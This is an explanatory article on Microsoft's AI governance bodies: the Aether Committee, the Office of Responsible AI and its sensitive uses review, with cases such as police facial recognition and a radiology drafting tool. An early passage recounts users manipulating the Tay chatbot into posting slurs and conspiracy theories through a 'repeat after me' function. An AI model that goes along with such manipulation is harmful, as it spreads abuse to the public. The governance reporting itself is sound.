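# Microsoft's Aether Committee, Office of Responsible AI and sensitive uses review

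## What are these bodies, and why did Microsoft create them?

The Aether Committee and the Office of Responsible AI are bodies inside Microsoft that deal with the harm its artificial intelligence (AI) products might do. Aether, short for "AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research", brings together researchers, engineers, lawyers and policy staff to advise the company's senior leaders. The Office of Responsible AI (ORA), which Microsoft set up in 2019, writes the company's rules for building and using AI. It also runs the sensitive uses review, in which specialists examine AI projects that could seriously affect a person's legal status or opportunities, cause injury or restrict human rights. Product teams must notify ORA of a sensitive use and then go through extra steps, according to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission, part of an international disclosure scheme.

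ORA grew out of Aether. According to *Aether Committee*, a page on Eric Horvitz's website, Aether started the sensitive uses review and Microsoft moved it to ORA in 2019. Horvitz is a senior Microsoft scientist who has chaired Aether. *Our approach to responsible AI*, a 2020 Microsoft fact sheet, lists four functions for ORA: setting internal policy, preparing staff and customers to follow it, reviewing sensitive cases, and helping to shape new laws. Natasha Crampton, previously Aether's chief counsel, took charge of the office in July 2019. In ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?*, from 2020, she called ORA the "governance complement" to Aether's advisory work.

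A generative chatbot, such as the one Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, writes a new reply to whatever a person types, so its makers cannot list in advance everything it might produce. A system that classifies faces or scores loan applicants returns a fixed kind of answer, such as a match or a number, which its makers can check against cases with known answers.

### The Tay chatbot

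On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, an experimental Twitter chatbot built by its research and Bing divisions. The designers gave Tay the manner of a teenage girl and expected it to converse more naturally as it learned from users. Almost at once, some users made Tay post inflammatory statements through a "repeat after me" function, ITPro reported, and trolls taught it racial slurs and conspiracy theories, as Shepherd recounted in *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO*. Microsoft took Tay offline within a day. On 25 March the company's head of research, Peter Lee, publicly apologized for the offensive tweets, as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*.

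### Did Tay lead to the new bodies?

On 30 March, a week after Tay's launch, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, listed ethical principles for AI in a conference keynote, including human-centred design and trust. NDTV (2016) reported that Tay had led Microsoft to consider how much control to exert over the use of its tools. On 28 June, Nadella published an essay in *Slate* that set out six "musts" for AI and four for the humans living with it. Cosmic Log (2016) noted that the essay drew on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and appeared during a wider debate over whether AI could threaten humanity's long-term future.

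In September 2016, six months after Tay failed, a Quartz reporter asked Nadella what Microsoft had concretely done about ethical and accountable machines. He answered that his first job was to lay out principles and make developers conscious of them, and that he did not want to "keep a score card". He had learned from Tay that a system that learns from the public has to withstand people who deliberately feed it bad material, and that a company has to decide whether to launch in public straight away or watch the system somewhere else first. He was describing a change in design habits, and mentioned no committee, office or review procedure.

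Microsoft announced Aether at an event in London in July 2017. The panel would produce a design guide based on Nadella's 2016 principles, according to CCS Insight's *Microsoft Showcases Its AI Leadership*, so the link between the *Slate* essay and the committee is fairly clear. That same month, in *Faculty Summit 2017 focuses on technical breakthroughs and societal influences*, Horvitz (2017) explained the decision by pointing to rapid advances in face recognition, speech recognition and semi-autonomous vehicles, and to growing discussion of AI in high-stakes areas such as transport and criminal justice. Aether's job was to spot problems and potential abuses early. The link to Tay is weaker, since Horvitz did not mention it there or in the history of Aether on his website.

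In 2018 Microsoft published six principles for AI in *The Future Computed*, a book introduced by Brad Smith, the company's president, and Harry Shum, who ran its AI and research group. The principles are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Microsoft says they evolved from the 2016 principles, and Tay does have a documented influence here, because Nadella said at the London launch of his book *Hit Refresh* that the episode had "really influenced our design principles". The six are very general, however. In *Microsoft Seeks Responsible AI* (March 2020), a CCS Insight analyst counted more than 30 similar sets across the technology industry, many of them too abstract to guide anyone's work.

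That generality gave Microsoft a reason to create ORA that had little to do with any single scandal. In Microsoft's 2023 interview *Seven things to know about Responsible AI*, Crampton said the company founded the office to handle responsible AI as comprehensively as it already handled privacy, accessibility and security. Her staff then spent a long time working out what a principle such as accountability means in practice. Axios' *Microsoft out-savvies Google on AI ethics* (2019) supports her account, reporting that Microsoft had moved to build ethical considerations into its product release cycles, as it had earlier done with security and privacy reviews.

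The public argument over facial recognition may help explain why Microsoft created ORA, though it came too late to explain Aether, which was already a year old. In June 2018 Twitter users noticed a Microsoft marketing post from January about a contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which mentioned that the agency might use facial recognition. The controversy over the separation of migrant families at the southern border was then at its height, and some critics told Microsoft to cancel the contract. Smith replied in July, in Microsoft's *Facial recognition technology* (2018), that the contract covered email, calendars and document management and involved no facial recognition. He asked Congress to regulate the technology and disclosed that Microsoft had turned down some customers' requests for facial recognition because of human rights risks, partly on the basis of input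 from Aether.

Two executives later credited Tay with influencing Microsoft's approach to responsible AI. CCS Insight reported that in early 2020 Crampton said Tay, together with the failure of Microsoft's facial recognition to recognise certain skin tones, had been "instrumental" in shaping her office's governance policies. This is the best evidence of a causal link, since it comes from the person running the office less than a year after she took over. But the analyst traced guidelines for building bots and notices explaining the limits of facial recognition to those lessons, rather than a new institution. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, went further in February 2023 and called Tay "one of the catalyzing events" for the company's work on AI safety and ethics (Mollman, 2023, *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now*). He was speaking seven years after the event and three days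 after Microsoft had unveiled its new Bing chatbot, when it was useful for the company to say it had learned from Tay.

Press accounts of why Microsoft created these bodies differ in how much they mention Tay. ITPro described the chatbot as a wake-up call for a company that had few internal controls on AI. *What Does an AI Ethicist Do?*, a column in MIT Sloan Management Review, traced Aether to Nadella's speech and essay, and connected Tay only with the bot guidelines. Microsoft's own chronologies leave Tay out. *Emerging trends and considerations on how to govern AI* (Larter, 2023) and *Responsible AI at Microsoft* (Verdon, 2025), both slide presentations by Microsoft employees to outside audiences, began with the *Slate* essay. The omission is weak evidence about Tay's role, because few companies would open such a presentation with an embarrassment.

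Tay probably contributed to Microsoft's design principles and to some of ORA's later policies. It is plausible but unproven that Tay led Microsoft to found Aether.

### Founding dates and timeline

Microsoft has given both 2016 and 2017 as the year Aether began. According to Horvitz's page, he and Smith founded the committee in 2016, but the page also describes 2017 as its first year. The company's 2020 fact sheet gives 2016. Later statements, including Crampton's interview and Smith's post *Meeting the AI moment* (2023), usually give 2017. Most likely, the founders agreed on the committee in 2016, and it began regular work and became public the following year. Accounts of who founded it also differ. In *Satya Nadella email to employees* (2018), Nadella credited Shum and Smith and did not name Horvitz.

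ORA's founding date is more certain. Microsoft consistently gives it as 2019, although ITPro put it a year earlier. The company presented the office publicly in January 2020. The timeline below follows Microsoft's chronologies and takes some exact dates from press reports.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2016 | Microsoft releases Tay and withdraws it within a day |
| June 2016 | Nadella publishes his *Slate* essay on AI |
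| July 2017 | Microsoft announces Aether |
| 2017 | An Aether working group proposes the criteria for a sensitive use |
| 2018 | Microsoft adopts its six AI principles and, separately, principles for facial recognition |
| 2019 | Microsoft creates ORA, moves the sensitive uses review into it, and issues the first Responsible AI Standard, its internal rules for building AI systems |
| January 2020 | Microsoft presents ORA to the public |
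| 2021 | Microsoft publishes a description of how the whole programme fits together |
| June 2022 | Microsoft publishes the second version of the Standard |

The dates on which Microsoft issued its rules are a poor guide to when employees had to follow them. In spring 2020, Crampton told ITPro that teams had been piloting the first Standard for nearly five months and that she expected it to reach the whole company in 2021.

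### Advice, review, approval and veto

How much these bodies mattered depends on what they could do when a product team or salesperson disagreed with them. An adviser gives an opinion that the recipient can disregard. A reviewer examines a particular project and records its problems, but may have no say in what happens next. If a launch needs a body's approval, the product can't be released until that body agrees. A body with only a veto can stop a launch that everyone else wants, but the launch goes ahead if the body does nothing.

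A company can give different people the jobs of advising its directors, overseeing releases and supporting risk assessments. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) treats these as separate jobs, any of which an ethics board might do, and cites Aether as an example of a body that advises. According to the paper, a board may be able to veto a launch, or at least delay it, if the company has granted it that power, but it usually cannot force the directors to act. The paper's other examples include Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, and the ethics board of Axon, which makes tasers. Nine of the Axon board's eleven members resigned after the company announced plans in 2022 for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board.

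Descriptions of Microsoft's arrangements often blur the difference between having influence and having the power to stop something. When Microsoft announced Aether in 2017, CCS Insight described an advisory panel, while Xconomy's *Microsoft Paints Picture of Helpful A.I., Deployed to Benefit Humans* described one that would report directly to Nadella and serve as a check on the company's AI development. Both can be true, since a committee can influence the chief executive without being able to stop anything. ITPro later described Aether most plainly, as a "non-binding advisory body". That matches Smith's wording in 2018, when he said that Aether gave input and Microsoft turned customers down.

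It is less clear whether the sensitive uses review was only advisory. Horvitz's page describes a process of "careful review, guidance, and potential gating" before deployment. Gating means holding a product back until it meets some condition, which goes beyond advice. But the word "potential" leaves open how often this happened, and according to the same page, the company made the decisions to decline or limit customer projects, acting on the reviewers' guidance.

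## How did the Aether Committee work, and what could it decide?

Between 2017 and 2019, the Aether Committee studied difficult questions about Microsoft's AI and recommended what to do. The company's most senior executives made the final decision on the hardest questions. Aether could therefore change what Microsoft built or sold only by persuading people with more authority.

### Members and working groups

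Accounts differ on whether Horvitz or Shum founded the committee with Smith, but Horvitz chaired it. Axios reported in April 2019 that Smith and the head of Microsoft's AI and research group led it at the executive level. Smith was then both president and the company's most senior lawyer, according to Wired's *Tech Firms Move to Put Ethical Guard Rails Around AI* (2018), so Aether's recommendations were likely to be read.

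The members all worked for Microsoft. Smith and Shum described them in 2018 as senior leaders from the engineering, research, consulting and legal organisations. ITPro reported that by 2020 the committee also included people from sales and a representative of the Office of the Chief Economist. Axios reported that Aether had more than 100 employees. That is too many for a committee of senior leaders, so the figure probably includes the working groups, which did much of the detailed work.

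The main committee set up these groups on particular subjects, and experts in each subject co-chaired them. At least some co-chairs also had other jobs. Saleema Amershi, for example, co-chaired the group on human-AI interaction and collaboration while managing a Microsoft Research team that builds tools for designing AI products, according to her Stanford HAI profile page. In 2018, Microsoft created a full-time post in AI policy and ethics, held by Tim O'Brien, who reported partly to Horvitz. O'Brien told MIT Sloan Management Review that he spent his time on speeches, customer meetings and research into attitudes in different countries, but he did not describe reviewing projects.

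In its 2020 fact sheet Microsoft listed six working groups:

- sensitive uses of AI
- bias and fairness
- intelligibility and explanation, meaning whether people can understand why a system produced a given result
- reliability and safety
- human-AI interaction
- engineering best practices

The number of groups seems to have varied. Aether had seven according to VentureBeat's *How Microsoft, OpenAI, and OECD are putting AI ethics principles into practice*, which reported on a University of California, Berkeley, study of Aether in 2020.

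Most of these groups worked on engineering problems and had little to do with refusing customers. They wrote guidelines and built software, including Fairlearn, which helps developers measure whether a model treats groups of people differently, and InterpretML, which helps them see what drives a model's predictions. In March 2020 Aether, Microsoft Research leaders and nearly 50 engineers from a dozen organisations released an ethics checklist for people who build AI, VentureBeat reported. Aether also trained sales teams to recognise uses of AI that worried the company. It helped improve Microsoft's face analysis service after outside research found it much less accurate for black women than for white men, according to Wired.

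An all-employee committee knows the products and the people who make them, but it may also share those people's blind spots. Research by Aether's contributors gives some reason to worry about this. Microsoft's roundup of that research described a survey in which AI practitioners often gave less weight than the American public to values associated with responsible AI. The survey did not single out Aether's members, who had presumably thought about these values more than most of their colleagues. Still, the committee had no outside member to speak for the people Microsoft's products would affect.

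### How a question reached senior leaders

From 2017, the sensitive uses working group had draft criteria for identifying sensitive projects, such as a customer's request for a custom AI system that could do serious harm if it failed or if someone misused it. Members of the group examined such cases, compared them with earlier ones and drafted guidance for the product teams and the company.

The group then presented difficult or new cases to the main committee, which discussed and refined the draft guidance. Aether took questions that were still unresolved, or that raised considerations new to Microsoft, to the Senior Leadership Team, Nadella's group of top executives. According to Eric Horvitz's website, the executives received a summary of the case and the results of both discussions, often with several options and an assessment of the tradeoffs between them.

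When the committee offers three options instead of a single recommendation, an executive can choose the most commercially convenient one without visibly rejecting the committee's advice. But a list of tradeoffs also makes it harder to claim later that nobody had pointed out the risk. Horvitz has published none of these papers, so it is impossible to tell whether the options usually included turning the customer down.

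Aether had an advisory role, and the Senior Leadership Team was the "final decision-maker" on the most sensitive, novel and significant AI matters, according to a Microsoft training unit on AI governance. The unit describes the arrangement after Microsoft had created ORA, but it matches Horvitz's 2018 account, in which recommendations went up to senior leadership.

It is less clear who decided the ordinary cases that never reached senior leadership, because Horvitz's website does not identify the managers involved. The head of a product or sales team probably decided, knowing that Aether could raise the matter with their superiors. If so, the committee had more influence over daily business than its advisory status suggests, though no published case from these years shows a manager backing down because Aether might do this.

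### The 2018 statement on lost sales

Horvitz made the strongest public claim for Aether's influence on 9 April 2018, in a lecture at a Carnegie Mellon University conference on AI ethics. He said that "this committee has teeth" and that "significant sales have been cut off", according to GeekWire. He added that Microsoft had written limits into other deals, one of which barred the customer from using pattern recognition software to identify faces or make similar predictions.

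Horvitz did not name the customers, describe the applications that Microsoft had ruled out or put a value on the lost business. When GeekWire asked for more details, Microsoft said only that it had created Aether to "identify, study and recommend" policies and practices. It neither repeated nor denied the claim about sales.

Even the phrase "cut off" is ambiguous, since it could mean that Microsoft ended contracts with existing customers or that it turned down new ones. CIO Dive, in a report that it later clarified, wrote of "potential customers" whose plans conflicted with Microsoft's human rights commitments. That suggests Microsoft never signed these deals, which would be cheaper and less disruptive than withdrawing a product from an existing customer.

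Later that spring, Horvitz told Wired that Aether had prompted Microsoft to refuse business from corporate customers and to attach conditions to some deals. He again declined to give details, but said that the cases typically involved companies that wanted custom AI projects. This suggests that Aether had most effect on individual contracts. Someone at Microsoft has to agree to a custom project before work begins, whereas customers can start using a standard cloud service without asking.

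The claim is probably true in outline. Smith's disclosure about facial recognition customers three months later supports it, and two senior figures at a listed company would have taken a strange risk by making a false statement about lost revenue. But both men had an interest in showing that the committee mattered, and nobody outside Microsoft has confirmed a particular lost sale from this period. There is also no figure for how many cases Aether considered, or how often executives went ahead against its advice, so it is unclear how common refusals were or how much influence the committee had.

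"Teeth" is also a generous word for advice that executives were free to reject.

Wendell Wallach, a Yale ethicist, raised a related objection in Wired's article. He argued that purely internal processes like Microsoft's are hard to trust, particularly when outsiders cannot see into them and they have no independent channel to the company's board of directors. Aether fits that description well, since by Horvitz's account it reported no higher than the executives who were also responsible for selling the products. In the Pittsburgh lecture, Horvitz himself imagined outside checks by a body like the US Food and Drug Administration or Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for safety.

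### What moved to ORA in 2019

When Microsoft created ORA, Aether handed it the sensitive uses review, the part of Aether's work that came closest to controlling projects. ORA made the review more formal. Aether's experts helped ORA write the Responsible AI Standard, but ORA was responsible for making sure teams followed it. A separate engineering group, Responsible AI Strategy in Engineering (RAISE), helped developers put the rules into practice.

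ITPro attributed the change to Aether's weakness, writing that the committee's limits in "affecting change soon became clear". Horvitz presents it as a success, in which Aether helped create a permanent office for work it had begun. Both explanations can be true, because a committee of people with other jobs can work out how to judge a new kind of case but is badly placed to process a steady flow of them or to check that more than 100,000 employees are following a rule.

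Aether continued to handle questions that did not yet have settled answers. Crampton told ITPro that Microsoft used the committee as a "thought leadership body" for difficult problems. In practice, its work still overlapped with ORA's. ITPro reported in 2020 that the two sorted through customer cases together and passed recommendations to senior leaders. Microsoft's training unit still describes lessons from Aether's working groups as "key" when the company declines or limits a sensitive use.

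### Laser studies and media provenance

Aether examines new questions mainly through what Horvitz calls a Laser study. It begins with a technology that might prove disruptive, often before there is a finished product or a customer. Aether brings together experts from several parts of the company, who spend weeks or months working out what the technology can do and how it might cause harm. They recommend immediate precautions and longer-term research, and report to senior leaders. Aether did such studies of the programming assistant GitHub Copilot and the language model GPT-4 before their general release, and also advised the product teams.

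The name "Laser study" may be newer than the practice. In slides for a June 2022 lecture, *AI Advances, Responsibilities, and Governance*, Horvitz (2022) called the Copilot work a "special Aether study". The slides list its output as "requests", which fairly describes a Laser study's authority. Horvitz mentions no rule that a product team must wait for a study to finish or accept its findings.

New technologies do not automatically get a Laser study. Someone has to decide that a technology deserves one, and Horvitz does not explain who decides or on what grounds. The sensitive uses review, by contrast, has written criteria, and a project that meets them is supposed to go through it. The advantage of a Laser study is that experts look at a technology months before release, when they can still influence its design. A reviewer who first sees it a week before launch can do little except ask for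 a delay.

Horvitz's slides also give an example of an early technology analysis leading to a product review. By then, software could imitate a person's voice from a small amount of recorded speech. The analysis identified new kinds of fraud and impersonation, and recommended policies to restrict some uses while allowing acceptable ones. Microsoft then put its own product, Custom Neural Voice, through a sensitive uses review, and required customers to apply for access and commit to its AI principles.

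The best-documented result of Aether's longer investigations is its work on media provenance, establishing where a photograph, recording or video came from and how people have altered it. In 2019 Aether started a project on the threat that AI-generated fakes posed to journalism. Its members concluded that software for detecting fakes would fail, so they decided to certify genuine material instead. A file would carry a record of its origin and later changes, which a viewer's device could check. Horvitz called the goal "glass-to-glass" authentication, from the camera's lens to the viewer's screen.

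This needed cooperation from publishers and other technology companies. Members of the Aether team visited the BBC's headquarters in 2019, and Microsoft, the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and the *New York Times* founded Project Origin. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) followed, and its early members included Adobe, Arm, Intel and the verification company Truepic. It released an open technical standard on 26 January 2022. More than 100 companies now belong to the coalition, according to Horvitz's website.

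As an advisory committee, Aether needed no power over anyone to produce this work, which lasted longer than its advice. But the project was easy for Microsoft to support because no product team had to delay a launch and no salesperson had to lose a customer. It is therefore poor evidence of what happened when following Aether's advice required sacrifices like these.

### Two outside studies

Critics doubted that company ethics bodies changed anything when their advice was expensive to follow. In a 2018 report, the AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University, argued that ethical codes can deflect criticism "without ceding any power" over how companies develop technology. A press article excerpted in the institute's *The Google AI ethics board with actual power is still around* quoted this argument in discussing advisory boards at Microsoft, Facebook and Axon. The argument was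 about the industry in general and was not based on a study of Aether. Two studies looked at Microsoft more closely.

Jessica Cussins Newman, a research fellow at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, published *Decision Points in AI Governance* in 2020. She compared three attempts to put ethical principles into practice: Aether, OpenAI's gradual release of its GPT-2 language model, and the AI principles adopted by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Newman relied partly on interviews with leaders at each organisation, including Horvitz. VentureBeat reported that the study contained previously unpublished information about Aether's structure and its seven working groups. Microsoft had announced the committee three years earlier but had disclosed little about it.

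Newman found that Aether had influenced policy as well as individual deals. It helped write Microsoft's internal policy on contracts with the US Department of Defense, and it had a role in deciding policy on the use of facial recognition in a federal prison. These examples are more specific than anything Horvitz said in 2018, and they involve government customers, whereas he had talked to Wired mainly about companies.

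Newman concluded from Aether that ethical leadership has to come from the top. This supports the view that the committee worked because executives backed it, but it also implies that the committee could lose influence if their priorities changed. Newman cautioned that none of her three cases was necessarily an ideal model for other organisations. VentureBeat reported no judgement from her on Aether's secrecy, but she warned that companies seen to depart from their stated principles might face a backlash from employees, users and the public.

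The World Economic Forum's *Responsible Use of Technology* (2021) was a white paper entirely about Microsoft. The Forum produced it with the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University, as the first in a series meant to collect useful methods from companies and encourage others to share theirs. The center described Microsoft as a partner in the work in its announcement, *Ethics Center, WEF, Microsoft Partner to Model Responsible Tech* (2021).

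The researchers looked at how Microsoft's culture had changed, which tools and procedures it had created and how well these worked. The World Economic Forum's *4 lessons on designing responsible, ethical tech* (2021) presents their conclusions: change starts with a company's culture; practical tools make it easier; employees should have personal goals for responsible AI that count in their performance reviews; and responsible products are better products. The researchers also compared Microsoft's practices with the best practices that the Markkula Center had published in 2018, and found that the company had adopted or begun to adopt most of them.

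The Forum's summary agrees with Microsoft's own account of how authority was divided. It places Aether, ORA and RAISE at the centre of a network, with Aether supplying "scientific and engineering advice and expertise" and ORA handling policy and sensitive uses. It does not discuss how often executives followed Aether's advice, or Microsoft's refusal to identify the business it had turned down. It also omits whom the researchers interviewed and which internal records they saw. Its claim that some Microsoft products might have been less responsible without these procedures is plausible, but it includes no comparison with similar products built without them.

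Newman's study is more informative about Aether than the Forum's because it contains new facts about the committee's structure and the policies it influenced. The Forum's study is better evidence of which procedures Microsoft had adopted by 2021 than of how they worked under pressure. Neither VentureBeat's report nor the Forum's summary includes a case in which Aether advised against a project and the executives overruled it.

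## What happens in a sensitive uses review?

A sensitive uses review begins when an employee reports a project to ORA. It ends when ORA gives the project team requirements, or when Microsoft decides not to build or sell the system. In between, specialists work out what the system could do to people, look for similar past cases, and refer the hardest projects to a panel. Almost all the evidence about these steps comes from Microsoft, which has described the procedure several times but has published few cases.

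### The three criteria

A project is a sensitive use if its foreseeable use or misuse could meet any one of three criteria. The wording and examples here come from Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026):

- "A consequential impact on an individual's legal status or life opportunities." An example is a system that prioritises access to healthcare.
- "Significant physical or psychological injury." An example is a system that gives safety alerts in an industrial workplace.
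- The potential to "restrict, infringe upon, or undermine the ability to realize" a person's human rights. An example is a camera system in a public place that could restrict people's right to assemble.

The criteria cover well-meant systems as well as threatening ones. For example, a worker who relies on a safety alert could get hurt if it misses a danger.

Eric Horvitz's website has the fullest definitions. Legal status includes whether the authorities recognise someone as a minor, a parent or a disabled person, as well as marital, immigration and citizenship status. Life opportunities include credit, education, work, healthcare, housing, insurance and welfare benefits, and the terms on which people get them. A system that approves every loan but charges some borrowers more could therefore qualify. The human rights listed include privacy, freedom of movement and equal protection by the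 criminal justice system.

An Aether working group proposed the criteria in 2017, and Horvitz calls the definition "remarkably stable" since then. That is broadly right, but small differences in wording could affect what teams report. In *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, Microsoft's training unit for other businesses, the first category is the "denial of consequential services", which does not obviously cover a change in someone's legal status or a worse price for the same loan. This version is probably older, because it still sends the hardest cases to Aether's working group. Horvitz also refers to a "significant probability" of harm, whereas under the criteria in Microsoft's recent reports, it is enough that the system could cause harm. A team can more easily justify not reporting a system if the test is whether harm is likely rather than possible.

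The criteria depend on what a system might do to people, whatever technology it uses, so they are harder to apply to a general chatbot than to a system with one purpose. But the reference to foreseeable misuse is broad enough to cover many chatbots. According to openparliament.ca, a Microsoft witness also told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the second category includes systems "that might be used by vulnerable populations". A chatbot open to the public seems to fit that description.

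### Restricted and unsupported uses

Microsoft has two other labels that are easy to confuse with "sensitive". One is "restricted", which covers uses on which ORA has already placed specific limits, typically on developing or deploying the system, according to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). ORA updates these limits periodically. For example, it added restricted uses to stop Microsoft's staff from designing or deploying systems for purposes that the EU's AI Act bans, such as social scoring (rating people on their behaviour or character). Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) says the company enforced this by sending engineering teams questions about products already on the market, and that it kept the questions in the software teams use to document new systems. The company also gave sales staff guidance on what not to sell, and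 banned social scoring in its terms for business customers.

An unsupported use is one that Microsoft can foresee but did not design or test the system for, or one that it recommends customers avoid. Product teams consider these uses in the Impact Assessment, a form that records a system's purpose, the people it affects and its possible harms. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) gives an example that fits the definition, although Microsoft does not use the term there. A chatbot that answers employees' questions about their benefits should not answer questions about someone's performance at work if it has no information on the subject, because it may produce a realistic but false reply.

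If a use is restricted, the team can look up the rule. If it is sensitive, the team has to report it and get guidance specific to the project. If it is unsupported, Microsoft may only warn the customer, who can ignore the warning. But calling a dangerous use unsupported should not exempt a team from a review, because the three criteria apply to foreseeable misuse as well as intended use.

### Reporting a case

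Microsoft employees must report any project that meets the criteria, whether they are selling a system to a customer or building one for Microsoft. They enter it in a central submission tool, which sends it to their local Responsible AI Champ. Champs are employees in engineering and sales teams whom Microsoft's leaders appoint to spot AI risks and help with reviews.

The training unit follows one real case through the procedure. A law enforcement agency asked Microsoft to develop a facial recognition system to supplement its existing identity checks. The agency wanted to use it to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. A Microsoft employee submitted all three uses for review and listed them separately, which let the reviewers refuse one without refusing the others.

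If nobody reports a project, ORA's specialists may never see it. This is the biggest weakness in the procedure, because the people who have to report a project are often the ones who want it to go ahead. A salesperson close to signing a contract has a reason to decide that the project does not meet the criteria. An engineer may fail to imagine how someone could misuse a product.

Microsoft tries to reduce this risk by training employees and by making teams consider the criteria while they are still designing a system. It reported in January 2021 that more than 145,000 employees had learned about the review in a mandatory course the previous year. Daniel Kluttz, who runs the review programme, said in the Microsoft podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation* (Sullivan, Charo and Kluttz) that "we force all of our teams" to consider the criteria during design.

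This worked for Copilot for Security, a generative AI product that helps analysts respond to cyberattacks. According to Microsoft's 2024 report, the team noticed while completing its Impact Assessment, with its Champ's help, that the product might be a sensitive use. It reported the product early in development, when the design is easiest to change. But Microsoft chose the example, and a team that missed the problem would not appear in such a report. The company's accounts of the programme mention no penalty for failing to report a case and no estimate of how often this happens.

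The duty to report also has a limit. In *Governing AI*, a policy paper from May 2023, Microsoft wrote that a review is triggered when its own personnel help develop or deploy a system. A customer who builds something alone on Microsoft's standard cloud services would not normally trigger one. Microsoft may have reviewed the underlying service, but that is different from examining how a particular police force or insurer plans to use it.

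### Gathering facts and looking for precedent

When someone reports a case, ORA's Sensitive Uses team decides whether it meets the criteria. If it doesn't, the review can end there. This is reasonable if employees report anything doubtful, as they should, but if the team wrongly rules a case out, nobody looks at the project as a sensitive use again.

For cases that continue, the Champ works with ORA and the project team to establish the facts and assess how the system would affect individuals and society. ORA's reviewers read the Impact Assessment and product documents, question the team and often consult experts elsewhere in the company. According to Microsoft's 2023 paper, the reviewers include former data scientists, academics, policy analysts, lawyers and diplomats.

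The reviewers still depend heavily on what the project team tells them. A Champ who works alongside that team knows the product well and can ask better questions than an outsider, but may find it awkward to hold up a colleague's launch. ORA's involvement partly offsets this, since its staff do not work for the product or sales team.

The Champ and ORA also search past cases for guidance on similar uses. If they find any, they can apply it without asking a panel to consider the question again. Kluttz said his team may be less concerned about "a new spin on an old thing" and looks more closely at new technologies or risks. This makes sense for an office that handles hundreds of cases a year.

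Precedent can also mislead, because two systems may use the same technology in very different circumstances. Facial recognition at the entrance to an office resembles facial recognition at a prison entrance, but an office worker who objects can usually ask for a pass card. Precedents can also become outdated if software becomes accurate enough to undermine an old reason for refusing it, or if a product gains features that the original reviewers never considered. Microsoft does reopen some questions. For example, it reviewed Custom Neural Voice, its voice-imitation service, several times as the product developed and became more widely available. But it does not publish its precedents, so outsiders cannot check whether it treats similar customers alike.

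In the law enforcement case, the Champ worked with ORA, the customer and the sales staff responsible for the account. They decided that all three uses needed more expert attention and sent them to Aether's Sensitive Uses Working Group.

### Deliberation by a panel

According to the training unit, the working group discussed cases that had no precedent or needed more expertise, and the hardest cases could go through the main Aether Committee to senior executives.

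By 2023, Microsoft was describing a Sensitive Uses Panel in place of the working group. The panel's members are Microsoft experts from several parts of the world who work in engineering, research, human rights, policy, law and customer-facing teams. The criteria for sending a case to the panel had also widened. In January 2021, Microsoft wrote that it deliberated when a case had no precedent. Two years later, it said that the panel considered "particularly high-impact or novel-use cases", so a very serious case could go there even if Microsoft had seen something similar before.

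The panel gives "review and advice", and the Sensitive Uses team then issues the requirements. Most cases probably never reach the panel, though Microsoft has not published the proportion. If reviewers wrongly judged a case to be routine, the panel would not review it.

In the law enforcement case, the working group judged each use separately. It decided Microsoft should not support facial recognition at traffic stops. The group called this use "premature" because neither the technology nor the "broader ecosystem" was mature enough to prevent harm when the software made mistakes. Microsoft did not define this ecosystem, but it presumably includes laws, police training and ways for people to challenge a false match.

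In its note on the decision, Microsoft cited research showing that facial recognition was more likely to misidentify women and people from minorities. Police might therefore wrongly stop or arrest people in these groups more often. Microsoft also stressed that a traffic stop is an uncontrolled environment. Bad light or an awkward camera angle can make a face harder to recognise, and an officer may have to act on the result within seconds.

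The risk of a mistake also depends on how the police planned to use the software. The training unit first describes the request as checking drivers' identities, but later describes the rejected use as looking for "persons of interest". Checking a driver against the photograph on a licence takes one comparison, while looking for a suspect means comparing the driver with everyone on a list, and each comparison is another chance to make a mistake.

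Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 10,000 comparisons. If the police compare an innocent driver with one suspect, the chance of a false match is 0.01%. If they compare the driver with 10,000 suspects, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63%, assuming the errors are independent. Requiring a closer match can lower this figure, but the software then misses more of the people the police are looking for. Microsoft did not say whether the working group would have accepted a simple comparison with the driver's licence.

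The group reached a different decision on prison check-in and on verifying prisoners' identities inside the prison. Microsoft agreed to help design and develop a proof of concept, a trial version to test whether the idea worked. It required safeguards to keep people in control of the system and a way for Microsoft and the customer to exchange feedback. The agency had to train the staff who would use the system and return to Microsoft before extending it to other uses.

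The training unit does not explain in detail why the prison uses were acceptable. The likely reason is that a prison can control the cameras and lighting, already knows who its prisoners are, and can have staff check a doubtful match before anything happens to the person. These are good reasons to expect fewer mistakes, but they leave other human rights questions open, such as whether prisoners can refuse a scan in practice. If the working group discussed this, Microsoft left it out of the published account.

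The final condition can also let a use escape review, because Microsoft relied on the agency to come back if it wanted to use facial recognition somewhere else. If the agency could extend the system without Microsoft's help, Microsoft might not find out.

### Guidance, conditions, refusals and new rules

The mildest outcome is guidance, which might cover technical changes, staff training or a narrower project scope. The reviewers may instead set conditions, which Microsoft's 2023 paper describes as requirements "for the project to move forward", in addition to those that the Responsible AI Standard imposes on every team. A Microsoft witness in Canada similarly said that the company's governance team would "review whether we can move forward" with a system, according to openparliament.ca.

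Smart Impression, which uses a language model to draft the summary of important findings in a radiology report, is a good example of a feature released with conditions. One danger was that the draft would not match what the radiologist had found. After the review, the product team kept the feature off by default, required radiologists to approve each draft before it could enter a patient's record, and gave them a way to report problems. Microsoft then tried the feature with more than 100 radiologists, who used it on 40,000 reports, before a wider release. By the end of the public preview, radiologists were accepting half the drafts unchanged and almost three-quarters with no more than minor edits.

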